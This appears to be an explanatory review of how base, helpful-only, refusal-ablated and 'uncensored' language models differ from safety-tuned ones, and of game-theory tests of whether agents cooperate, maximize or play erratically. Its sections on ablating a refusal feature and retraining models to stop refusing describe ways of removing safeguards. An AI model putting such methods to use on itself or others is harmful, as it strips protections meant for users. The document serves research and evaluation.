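# How removing or weakening safety training changes AI agents' strategic behaviour

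## Models with less safety training and the games used to compare them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn such models into agents by treating their output as actions, such as naming a price, accepting or rejecting an offer, or taking a share of a resource that others also want. Before release, a developer usually trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and treat people considerately. Some versions lack part or all of that training. Developers publish copies from earlier in training and run internal tests on versions that were never trained to refuse, and other people alter released models to stop them refusing.

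Two questions follow for situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The first is whether post-training, meaning all training after the initial training on text, makes agents more cooperative. The second is whether agents without it play as self-interested maximizers, choosing whatever earns them most, or play erratically, making choices that don't consistently benefit anyone. Playing as a maximizer requires identifying the move that earns the most and choosing it reliably, and a model that only continues text may do neither.

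Most controlled experiments compare models before and after all of post-training, which covers far more than safety. A change in play between two such models could come from learning to follow instructions or from practice at mathematics, with safety training contributing little. It therefore helps to specify which training each version of a model has had.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal about bargaining, cheating and cooperation, because people write about all of these, but the developer has not yet trained it to answer as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions,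 as if it were writing a page of exam exercises.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of openly released models. The developers of each family followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example responses that show the desired behaviour. SFT teaches the model to treat a prompt as a request and to reply in a certain form. It also passes on whatever manners and values the examples contain.

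Preference optimization usually comes next: training that raises the probability of the responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the developer trains the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the ideal result of reward training as a formula:

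p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here p_old(x) is the probability of response x before the training, r(x) is its reward, and β is a constant that sets how close the new model stays to the old one. Suppose a model is equally likely to accept or reject an offer, accepting earns 1 more in reward, and β is 0.5. After training, the odds of accepting are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model accepts 88% of the time. A moderate difference in reward has therefore made its choice nearly predictable. However, people mostly rate answers to ordinary requests, not moves in games, so any effect on play has to carry over from training on those answers.

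Developers can continue training well past this point. Liu and colleagues followed one of the families, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages, including a round of reinforcement learning for instruction-following after RLHF.

Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), which studies how safety training affects the usefulness of answers, includes both safety-focused fine-tuning and safety-focused preference optimization in the term, but excludes measures such as filtering harmful text from the training data. Because safety training is not a separate stage, a model at the SFT stage may already have had plenty of it, or none.

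Safety training also teaches models more than how to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI approach that rewards the most useful answer that stays within safety limits, such as a general explanation with a caution. In the paper's comparison of released models, gpt5-r, which had this training, gave safe responses more often than the older o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Removing such a model's refusals would presumably leave a good part of its safety training in place.

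Studies differ in what they mean by "aligned". Shapira and colleagues use it for any model with post-training beyond next-token prediction, typically SFT plus RLHF or DPO. Liu and colleagues use it for the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after preference or reward training. That training is DPO in four of their seven model families, RLHF in two, and group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method, in DeepSeekMath. Because DeepSeekMath is a mathematics model, readers can infer from the label that its last checkpoint went through reward training, but very little about its safety.

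### What each version lacks and what it keeps

A safety-tuned model is a post-trained model that its developer released with the safety training intact. A commercial model can also have safeguards outside the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has added safeguards that block certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. In tests with malicious coding and computer-use requests, Mythos 5.1 still refused about as often as other recent Claude models. It is therefore also a safety-tuned model, and comparing it with Fable 5.1 cannot show what safety training does.

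A base model has no safety training, but it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions and has no settled character as an assistant. It has learned from text how both generous people and swindlers write. Given the record of a feud, it may continue the feud because that is what usually comes next in such records. If a base model defects more or less often than its post-trained successor, safety training is only one of several possible causes.

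A helpful-only model is closer to the comparison people usually have in mind. It has had most of the same post-training, so it follows instructions, but it has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers use these models to measure abilities that refusals would hide. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, so Anthropic could measure the underlying skill only in the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running an operation by itself. Outside evaluators sometimes get access to helpful-only models too. Anthropic has them test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

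Outsiders cannot tell from the label "helpful-only" whether the developer left out harmlessness training or trained it away afterwards, in which case the model might keep traces of it. It is also hard for them to know how much considerate behaviour a model learns from helpfulness training itself. Someone writing a training example about a quarrel between flatmates will probably recommend a fair compromise, even if nobody classes the example as safety training.

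A refusal-ablated model, often called "abliterated", is a safety-tuned model altered to disable an internal feature linked to refusing. It keeps almost all of its post-training, so it still follows instructions, holds a conversation and solves problems. Yoon and colleagues rely on this when they use ablated versions of four large open models as stand-ins for models without safety training. They checked whether ablation damaged some languages more than English on ordinary tasks, and found average deviations ranging from 0.56 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 1.93 for Qwen2.5-72B. These results suggest that ablation affects languages fairly evenly, but they do not measure how much ability a model loses overall, and Yoon and colleagues concede that ablation may slightly affect other capacities.

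They also gave the original and the ablated models harmless questions that sound dangerous, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. On two of the three question sets, differences in refusal explained only a small part of the judge's preferences. Even when both models answered, one answer was often more usable or covered more. Removing refusals can therefore change a model's replies to prompts it would have answered anyway. This result matters more for games, because a move in a bargaining game is a reply of that kind. If an ablated agent plays differently from the original, the difference may come from the lost safety training or from something else the ablation disturbed.

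The cleanest design compares two models whose training differs only in the safety data. Yoon and colleagues built such a pair from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has roughly eight billion weights. They trained both copies on the same 60,000 instruction examples in several languages, then gave one copy 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The copy without safety data is in effect a small helpful-only model with documented instruction data. Results from the pair broadly matched those from the ablation method. Both methods found the largest loss of helpfulness in English for this family of models, but they differed on Chinese, which was 16.4 points below English for the trained pair and 1.8 below for the ablated model. These tests measured question answering, and the pair played no games.

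"Uncensored" is a loose label for any openly released model that rarely or never refuses requests. Such a model may be refusal-ablated, a base model fine-tuned on instructions without refusals, or a safety-tuned model retrained on examples of compliance. Readers cannot tell what the model lacks unless its maker explains how it was made.

Some experiments instead train models further, for example to make a profit or to win. These experiments don't aim to remove the safety training, but the new objective may weaken it.

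### Games with a temptation to defect

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) divides the games researchers use into those with little or no communication, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and those where players talk as part of the game, such as negotiation. Many games in the first group are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if none do.

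The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version the points are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Since defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

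Liu and colleagues use a three-player version. Each player starts with 2 points and can donate, which takes points from the donor and gives points to each of the other two. When the donor loses 0.6 and the others gain 0.6 each, every player ends with 2.6 points if all three donate and 2 if none do. If only two donate, the third player ends with 3.2. A player who donates alone ends with 1.4.

In a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With three players and a factor of 1.8, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4 while the group as a whole gains 0.8. A player ends with 1.8 if everyone contributes, 1 if no one does, and 2.2 if only the other two do. Researchers can raise the return per unit to reduce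 the contributor's loss without changing the structure of the game, and see whether an agent's choices change in response.

In a common-pool resource game, players cooperate by taking less rather than by giving. They draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, three players each extract either 1 unit or 1.5, and every unit is worth 6.3 minus the total extraction. Each player earns 3.3 if all three take 1 unit and 2.7 if all three take 1.5. A player who takes 1.5 while the other two take 1 earns 4.2. The resource resets each round. In GovSim, a simulation that Feng and colleagues describe, agents instead talk to one another over many turns while sharing a resource, and what they take affects how long it lasts.

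Liu and colleagues' panel also includes games with a cooperative action that don't have this structure. In the volunteer's dilemma, one helper is enough for everybody. Everyone gets 4 if at least one player volunteers and nothing if nobody does, but each volunteer gives up 1.5 and so nets 2.5. Any volunteer beyond the first is wasted, so the highest cooperation rate is not the best outcome. In the assurance game, players can take a safe 3 points or join a project that gives them 3.6 if enough others join and nothing otherwise. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are both Nash equilibria, so even a purely selfish player should join if it expects the others to.

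The last two games on the panel are the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor either keeps 10 points or invests them. Investing gives each of two trustees a larger sum, and the trustees then choose whether to send some back. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus a penalty for the other, so each has a reason to claim slightly less than the other.

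### Games about dividing and pricing

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 10 points, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept 1 rather than get 0, and a proposer who knows that should offer 1. A 5–5 split can also be a Nash equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less, because the proposer then gains nothing by offering 4. But that threat is not credible from a responder who cares only about points, because once offered 4, the responder does better by accepting. A model that rejects low offers is giving up points, perhaps out of something like fairness, or perhaps because it has lost track of the rules.

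Alternating-offer bargaining extends this over several rounds. One player proposes a split, the other accepts or makes a counter-proposal, and delay shrinks the sum. How much it shrinks depends on each player's discount factor, δ: at δ = 0.8, 100 points in the next round are worth 80 now. Suppose there are only two rounds, with both players at 0.8. In the last round the second player can demand nearly everything, which is worth about 80 from the standpoint of the first round. So the first player must offer about 80 at once and can keep only 20. With no fixed last round, the theory gives the first proposer a share of

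(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the discount factors of the first and second player. If both are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If the second player is less patient, at 0.8, that rises to 71%. The formula gives a benchmark for a well-calculated demand, which need not be an even split. Between equally patient players the first proposer gets more than half, and the advantage shrinks as both grow more patient.

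The bargaining data that Shapira and colleagues use come from GLEE, a collection of economic games played in ordinary language. Players can attach a message to each proposal, and both get nothing if they run out of rounds. GLEE also includes a price negotiation in which a seller and a buyer each know privately what a good is worth to them and take turns proposing a price. The one responding can accept, reject, or leave to trade with another partner at their own valuation, which yields no gain. If the good is worth 80 to the seller and 120 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both, and they are negotiating how to split the 40. Holding out for a larger share can look greedy without being defection in the prisoner's dilemma sense.

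### Single rounds, repeated rounds and copies of one model

In a one-shot game, players make a single decision, with no earlier or later rounds. In a repeated game, the same players meet again, which changes which choice is in a player's self-interest. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where each round is followed by another with probability δ (which acts as a discount factor), a player may face a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Always cooperating gives the player 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start gives 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating gives at least as high an expected total when δ is one half or more.

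Liu and colleagues tell their agents that another round follows with 99% probability. With that probability, the calculation above gives 300 points for cooperating and 104 for defecting. A selfish player with any foresight should cooperate with the partner in that calculation, so a high cooperation rate in repeated play is weak evidence of goodwill. An agent that defects from the start of a long game may also be serving its own goals badly. A known final round removes much of the reason to cooperate, which is why the experimenters stopped recording after 200 rounds without announcing it in advance.

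In many experiments, every player is a copy of the same model. This setup, called self-play, shows how the copies behave as a group, but it makes the causes of that behaviour harder to trace. Replacing a base model with a post-trained one changes the player, its partners and the history they build up, so a small difference in the opening rounds can grow. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues also gave different checkpoints the same record of past rounds and compared only their next moves.

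### How a language model plays

Experimenters write the rules, the payoffs and the earlier rounds into a prompt and ask the model for a move. They commonly identify its move in one of two ways.

One way to get a move from a model is to have it write an answer. Liu and colleagues have each agent give a short rationale and then pick one of the permitted action labels. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different moves, so they draw 20 answers for each one-shot setting and run each repeated setting five times. They also vary how much of the game's history the prompt includes, showing agents at most the last two rounds or at most the last forty.

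The other way is to look at token probabilities before the model writes anything. Shapira and colleagues end the prompt with the opening of a structured answer, so that the next token has to be the decision, and read how much probability the model gives each option. They then divide by the total for all the permitted options:

p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")]

Shapira and colleagues use models' probabilities to predict what human players did. The models do not play the games themselves, and one that predicts human choices well would not necessarily make the same choices. To predict whether a player accepts an offer, they divide the probability the model puts on accepting by the total it puts on accepting and rejecting. If a model puts 0.45 on accepting, 0.40 on rejecting and the rest on unrelated words, the result is 0.53. This ratio means little when most of the probability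 lies on other words, so they drop any pair of models in which either puts less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted options.

Base models are hard to test under either method. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the structured ending with a looser one, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted options fell from around 90% to under 10%. Prompt format is another problem. A post-trained model usually receives its prompt in a chat template, with markers that separate the instructions, the user's turn and the reply, which a base model has never learned to use. Giving each model its native format means that both the model and the format differ, while using the same format for both puts one at a disadvantage. Shapira and colleagues tested the combinations of model and format to see whether the format alone could explain their results.

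Wording also affects how post-trained models play. Feng and colleagues cite studies of the prisoner's dilemma in which small changes to the instructions changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also warn that the classic games are probably in the training data. A model trained on many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma can produce the textbook move without reasoning about the payoffs it has been given.

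The usual summary of play in these games is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the action designated as cooperative. The rate doesn't show why a player chose an action. In a two-action game, a player that chooses at random with equal odds cooperates about 50% of the time, but a player that weighs its options might too. Telling them apart requires testing how their choices change with the payoffs.

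### What each comparison changes

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and SFT model of one family (Liu and colleagues) | Instruction-following, answer format, any safety examples in the data | Pretraining | Whether safety examples had any part in the effect |
| SFT model and its preference- or reward-optimized successor (Liu and colleagues) | Training on preferences or rewards, which may or may not concern safety | Pretraining and SFT | What the rewards favoured, which differs by family |
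| Base model and fully post-trained model (Shapira and colleagues) | All of post-training | Pretraining | Which part of post-training did the work |
| Helpful-only and safety-tuned versions of one model (Anthropic) | Safety training | Pretraining and most other post-training | How the developer made the helpful-only version |
| Matched copies with and without safety data (Yoon and colleagues) | 20,000 of 80,000 training examples | Everything else | Whether one small model stands for larger ones |
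| Refusal-ablated model and its original (Yoon and colleagues) | A feature linked to refusing, plus side effects | Almost all post-training | How much safety training survives outside refusal |
| Uncensored model and a safety-tuned one | Depends on the maker's method | Often unknown | Nearly everything, without documentation |
| Model retrained for profit and its starting point | A new objective on top of earlier training | The earlier training, at least at the outset | Whether the new objective weakened the safety training |
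| One set of weights with stricter or looser filters (Anthropic) | Safeguards around the model | All training | Nothing about training, which is identical |

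## Self-interested, cooperative and erratic play: how to tell them apart

A self-interested maximizer is a player that chooses whatever it expects to bring it the most points, given its beliefs about what the others will do. Formally, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(b) · u(a, b)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do (b), p(b) is the probability the player gives each possibility, and u(a, b) is the number of points the player itself would then get. Two maximizers with different beliefs can make opposite choices. In the assurance game, where staying out pays a safe 3 points and a successful project pays 3.6, a maximizer joins if it puts the chance of enough others joining above 3/3.6, or about 83%. A more pessimistic maximizer stays out.

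In a single prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player does best to defect whatever it believes the other player will do, because defecting scores higher against either move. If the same players will meet again, a self-interested player can have reason to cooperate. People who equate selfishness with defection are usually thinking of the single game.

### When a selfish player cooperates

The partner described earlier, who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, is playing a strategy called grim trigger. Against it, cooperating pays at least as well when δ, the probability of another round, is no lower than the gain from one defection divided by the gap between the highest payoff and the payoff for mutual defection:

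δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The threshold depends on how the partner punishes. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, forgives a defector who goes back to cooperating. A single defection against it gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile only when δ is at least two thirds. A partner who always cooperates never punishes, so a maximizer that has worked this out defects every time.

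When the last round is known, a selfish player does best against grim trigger by cooperating until that round and then defecting. Over ten rounds, this earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. The selfish player would therefore look friendly for nine rounds. If both players are maximizers and both know it, neither will cooperate in round ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

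People partly follow this logic. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games of random length with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as participants gained experience.

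### Whose points count

A player can also maximize something other than its own points, such as its own score plus w times its partner's score. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if w is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above one quarter. With w at 0.5, the player defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. This seemingly perverse pattern follows from a consistent goal, because the player gives up 1 point to give a defector 4 more, but would have to give up 2 to give a cooperator 3 more.

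Experimenters often tell the model which goal to have. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tell the model at the start of every game that its goal is to maximize its own cumulative payoff, and Liu and colleagues also state a long-run payoff objective in their repeated games. A model that then defects may be following that instruction. Such instructions can have very large effects. When Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, assigned three commercial models a selfish personality in a public goods game, contributions fell to about 2% or less in all three.

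A post-trained model may defect more than its base version simply because it follows the stated objective more closely, which complicates any comparison between the two.

### Conditional and unconditional cooperation

An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its partner does, while a conditional cooperator cooperates only with partners who cooperate. We can tell them apart by comparing how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round with how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Both rates are 100% for an unconditional cooperator, and for strict tit-for-tat they are 100% and 0%.

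Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured both rates for 25 released models, all of them post-trained:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso classes Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Flash, which almost never forgives, as a grudge-holder. A small difference in forgiveness rate can separate these classes. Gemini 3 Pro is classed as a grudge-holder with a rate of 2.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rate of 4.1%, is not. The rates also combine results from all opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only programmed opponents, some of which defect in every round, and refusing to cooperate with those reveals little about how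 forgiving a model is.

According to Affonso, LLaMA's pattern matches no known strategy. Its direction is the same as that of the player above with w at 0.5, if that player expects its partner to repeat its last move. Rates this low make that at best a partial explanation, but they are also a reason not to dismiss the pattern as noise.

An agent that cooperates only as long as its partner does could be either selfish or fair, because an agent maximizing its own payoff would also cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. The two can be told apart when the partner can no longer retaliate, or never would, because only the selfish agent would then defect.

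### Four things that "erratic" can mean

Random choice is the simplest pattern. The player's moves don't depend on the payoffs, the partner or earlier rounds.

Sensitivity to wording is different, because a player may be perfectly predictable under any one prompt and still behave differently when the prompt is reworded without changing the game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) studies the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. It uses several neutral wordings of each task because slight changes to a prompt significantly affect models' decisions. The language of the prompt can matter too. Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation in their public goods game often dropped faster in Vietnamese than in English.

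A player may also make an illegal move, or misread the game and make a legal one. In Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the numbers were penalties, so lower was better. They suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with very small numbers, tried to make its penalties as large as possible. From its moves alone, this would have looked like deliberate defection. Illegal moves raise a separate problem, because experimenters who discard them measure only the cases where the model understood the task.

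Finally, a player may react to history much as people do, by retaliating, holding grudges or giving up on a group. Its choices vary widely from round to round, but someone who knows the history can predict them. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling models that the current round of a public goods game was the last, then showing or hiding the record of earlier rounds. A player always earns more by keeping its unit in the last round, so the record should not affect a maximizer's choice. Showing the record lowered contributions by an average of 15.7 percentage points for SFT models and 12.0 for their preference- or reward-trained successors. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between model families and hiding the record also shortened the prompt. Still, the drop in contributions suggests that the models were neither maximizing nor choosing at random.

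### The coin-flipping player

A player that cooperates with probability one half in every round, whatever the payoffs, averages 4 against a constant cooperator, because it gets 3 half the time and 5 the other half. Against a constant defector it averages 0.5. Against another player like itself, all four outcomes are equally likely, and it averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

| Points per round | Constant cooperator | Constant defector | Coin-flipper |
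|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Flip a coin | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 3 |

This player is half cooperative if judged by its cooperation rate. A constant cooperator paired with it gets 1.5 points a round, half of what mutual cooperation would give, and cannot improve the player's behaviour by rewarding or punishing it. The player isn't selfish in any useful sense either, since it would score higher against every partner in the table by always defecting.

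Suppose a tit-for-tat player spends ten rounds with a constant cooperator and ten with a constant defector. It cooperates in all of the first ten rounds and one of the second ten, a rate of 55%. That is close to the coin-flipper's rate, although the two play very differently. The coin-flipper would earn slightly more from the same two partners, an expected 45 points against 39, because it exploits the constant cooperator half the time.

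### Tests that separate them

The table gives the results to expect from three simple players in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Test | Selfish maximizer | Conditional cooperator | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels, same payoffs | No change | No change | No change |
| Announced last round | Defects | Cooperates if its partner has | 50% |
| Partner that always cooperates | Defects once it expects no punishment | Cooperates | 50% |
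| Partner that always defects | Defects | Soon defects | 50% |
| All payoffs multiplied by ten | No change | No change | No change |

**Payoff sensitivity** is how much a player's choices change when the costs and benefits of cooperating change. Liu and colleagues measured cooperation at four values of a payoff, fitted a straight line to the results, and used the line's drop from the most favourable value to the least favourable as the measure of sensitivity. The lines were nearly flat for base models in several games. A flat line alone doesn't show that a player is choosing at random, because an unconditional cooperator always cooperates and a selfish player in a one-shot public goods game never does, so their lines are flat too.

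A steep drop in cooperation as the return on contributions falls shows that payoffs affect a player's choice, but it doesn't show that the player is maximizing its payoff. If three players all use grim trigger, contributing to the public good maximizes a player's payoff when δ, the chance of another round, is at least (1 − α)/(2α), where α is the return to each player per unit contributed. Liu and colleagues tested values of α from 0.4, where the threshold is 0.75, to 0.8, where it is 0.125. Their repeated games had a 99% chance of another round, so a maximizer that expected grim trigger from the others would contribute at every value of α tested. A maximizer that expected the others to contribute less as α fell might also contribute less.

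Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a stricter check, since it leaves the best choice unchanged. Huynh and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Noisy maximizing, in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(expected points), could explain some changes of this kind. Suppose such a player expects its opponent to cooperate in a single round, and defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating. It defects 88% of the time, but only 55% if the payoffs shrink to a tenth, so with small payoffs it can look like a player choosing at random. This simple model doesn't explain why GPT-4o defected more as payoffs shrank, although repeated play makes the comparison less direct.

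**Changing the action labels** tests whether a model is responding to words or to payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", three large models that had always cooperated began to play a noisy mixture. Neutral labels also need shuffling. Huynh and colleagues always call defection Option A, so a model that habitually picks the first option would look selfish. Affonso draws a new pair of letters for each trial and randomizes the order of the options. This removes the bias from the average but can hide its cause. A model that always picks the letter J, when J means "cooperate" in half of the trials, would cooperate 50% of the time. Sorting the results by letter would reveal this habit.

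**An announced last round** removes the threat of retaliation. In Affonso's ten-round games, whose length the models knew from the start, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and then not at all in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. We would expect Gemini's sudden drop from a selfish player with foresight. Claude's continued cooperation is harder to interpret, since it could reflect goodwill or, as Affonso acknowledges, a failure to reason backwards from the end.

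In a more tightly controlled version, Liu and colleagues gave models identical scripted histories and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. Averaged over base, SFT and later checkpoints, restraint in the common-pool resource game rose from 44% in the last-round condition to 59% in the continuing one. Contributions in the public goods game stayed at about 73% in both. Keeping the unit always earns more in a last round, so correct selfish calculation cannot explain most of those last-round contributions.

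Fixed strategies let an experimenter control the partner's behaviour. Affonso used 13 programmed opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that plays at random. Without such opponents, many sequences of moves are ambiguous. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

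Huynh and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a classifier to recognize strategies from sequences of moves. Their best version was right about 94% of the time on artificial games in which 5% of moves were errors. They kept only predictions made with more than 90% confidence, then used fixed rules to add any other strategies that fitted the same moves. The classifier's only labels were unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It had no label for random play, and the confidence filter would tend to remove players who chose their moves at random.

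**Consistency across budgets** tests whether any fixed set of preferences could explain a player's choices. Suppose a player has 100 points to spend on tokens for itself and for someone else. On one budget, its own tokens cost 1 point each and the other person's cost half a point, and it buys 80 for itself and 40 for the other person. On a second budget the prices are reversed, and it buys 40 for itself and 80 for the other person. On each budget, the bundle it chose on the other budget would have cost only 80 points, leaving 20 for more tokens. If the player always prefers more tokens to fewer, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices.

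The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of choices. Choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far a player falls short of this. It is 1 for consistent choices. In the example it is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only when the budgets shrink by 20%.

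Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such budgets. When it divided money between itself and another person, its average score was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people. The test could detect random play, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But when the researchers reworded the prices from units per point to points per unit, the model's average fell to 0.698. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the experiment shows that a change of wording can make highly rational-looking choices appear disordered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results from these tests still depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

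High consistency is not evidence of selfishness, because a player that kept everything, one that gave everything away and one that always spent half its points on each person would all get a consistency score of 1. GPT-3.5 gave its own payoff a weight of about 0.51, compared with about 0.74 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is even-handed and 1 is purely selfish.

**Variance across repeats** shows whether an average describes typical play. Over 50 rounds, a player choosing by coin flip would have a cooperation rate with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across runs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented the prisoner's dilemma as an unnamed task, Llama-3-8B cooperated 51% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 39 points, so some runs must have been mostly cooperative and others mostly not. There were at most five runs, but independent coin flips would be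 very unlikely to produce a spread that large. Early moves probably influenced the rest of each game. This variation between runs is separate from the randomness in how a model samples words. Making word sampling more random in Chen and colleagues' experiment increased invalid answers from 4.7% to 9.8% but left the consistency of the valid ones about the same.

### Why playing close to Nash is not enough

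Some researchers measure strategic skill by how closely play matches a Nash equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count how often each player takes each action over a game, then calculate the distance from those frequencies to the nearest equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If both chose by flipping a coin, it would be about 1.

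Move frequencies leave out the order of moves, which can decide who wins. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. With sampling randomness switched off, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step with each other, so the coins matched in every round and one player won all 50. The other could have won rounds by breaking the pattern once it noticed it, but it never broke the pattern. Each player showed heads exactly half the time, so the distance from equilibrium was still 0.00. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that this distance does not measure strategic coherence.

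A small distance from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma can be just as misleading. Llama-3-8B defected in nearly every round when the prompt named the game, but cooperated in every round when the same payoffs appeared in an unnamed task, again with no sampling randomness. Its near-perfect equilibrium play had depended on recognizing a famous game. Random payoffs make recognition much harder. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Llama-3-8B's play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in only 8%. The best of the four models, Qwen2.5-72B, came that close in 42%.

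A large distance from the one-round Nash equilibrium doesn't prove that an agent is playing badly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant mutual cooperation, which is at the maximum distance, as a complete failure to play Nash, but the game in their prompt has many rounds and no stated end. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate get 150 points each, and two who always defect get 50 each. If each player believes the other would punish a defection, cooperating can be the selfish choice.

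## Whether cooperation begins in pretraining or in post-training

A common argument credits RLHF with the cooperative play of chat models, the post-trained models that answer users in conversation:

1. Chat models cooperate more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma.
2. RLHF rewards considerate answers.
3. Therefore, RLHF made the models cooperative.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. Both premises could be true of a model that already cooperated before RLHF, even if RLHF then made it less cooperative. Ruling this out requires testing the base model, but the early studies tested only post-trained models.

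### The early evidence

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments. The model usually did not choose the move that earned it the most, and in the dictator game it leaned towards fairness more than people did. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite the study for the view that RLHF made the model prosocial.

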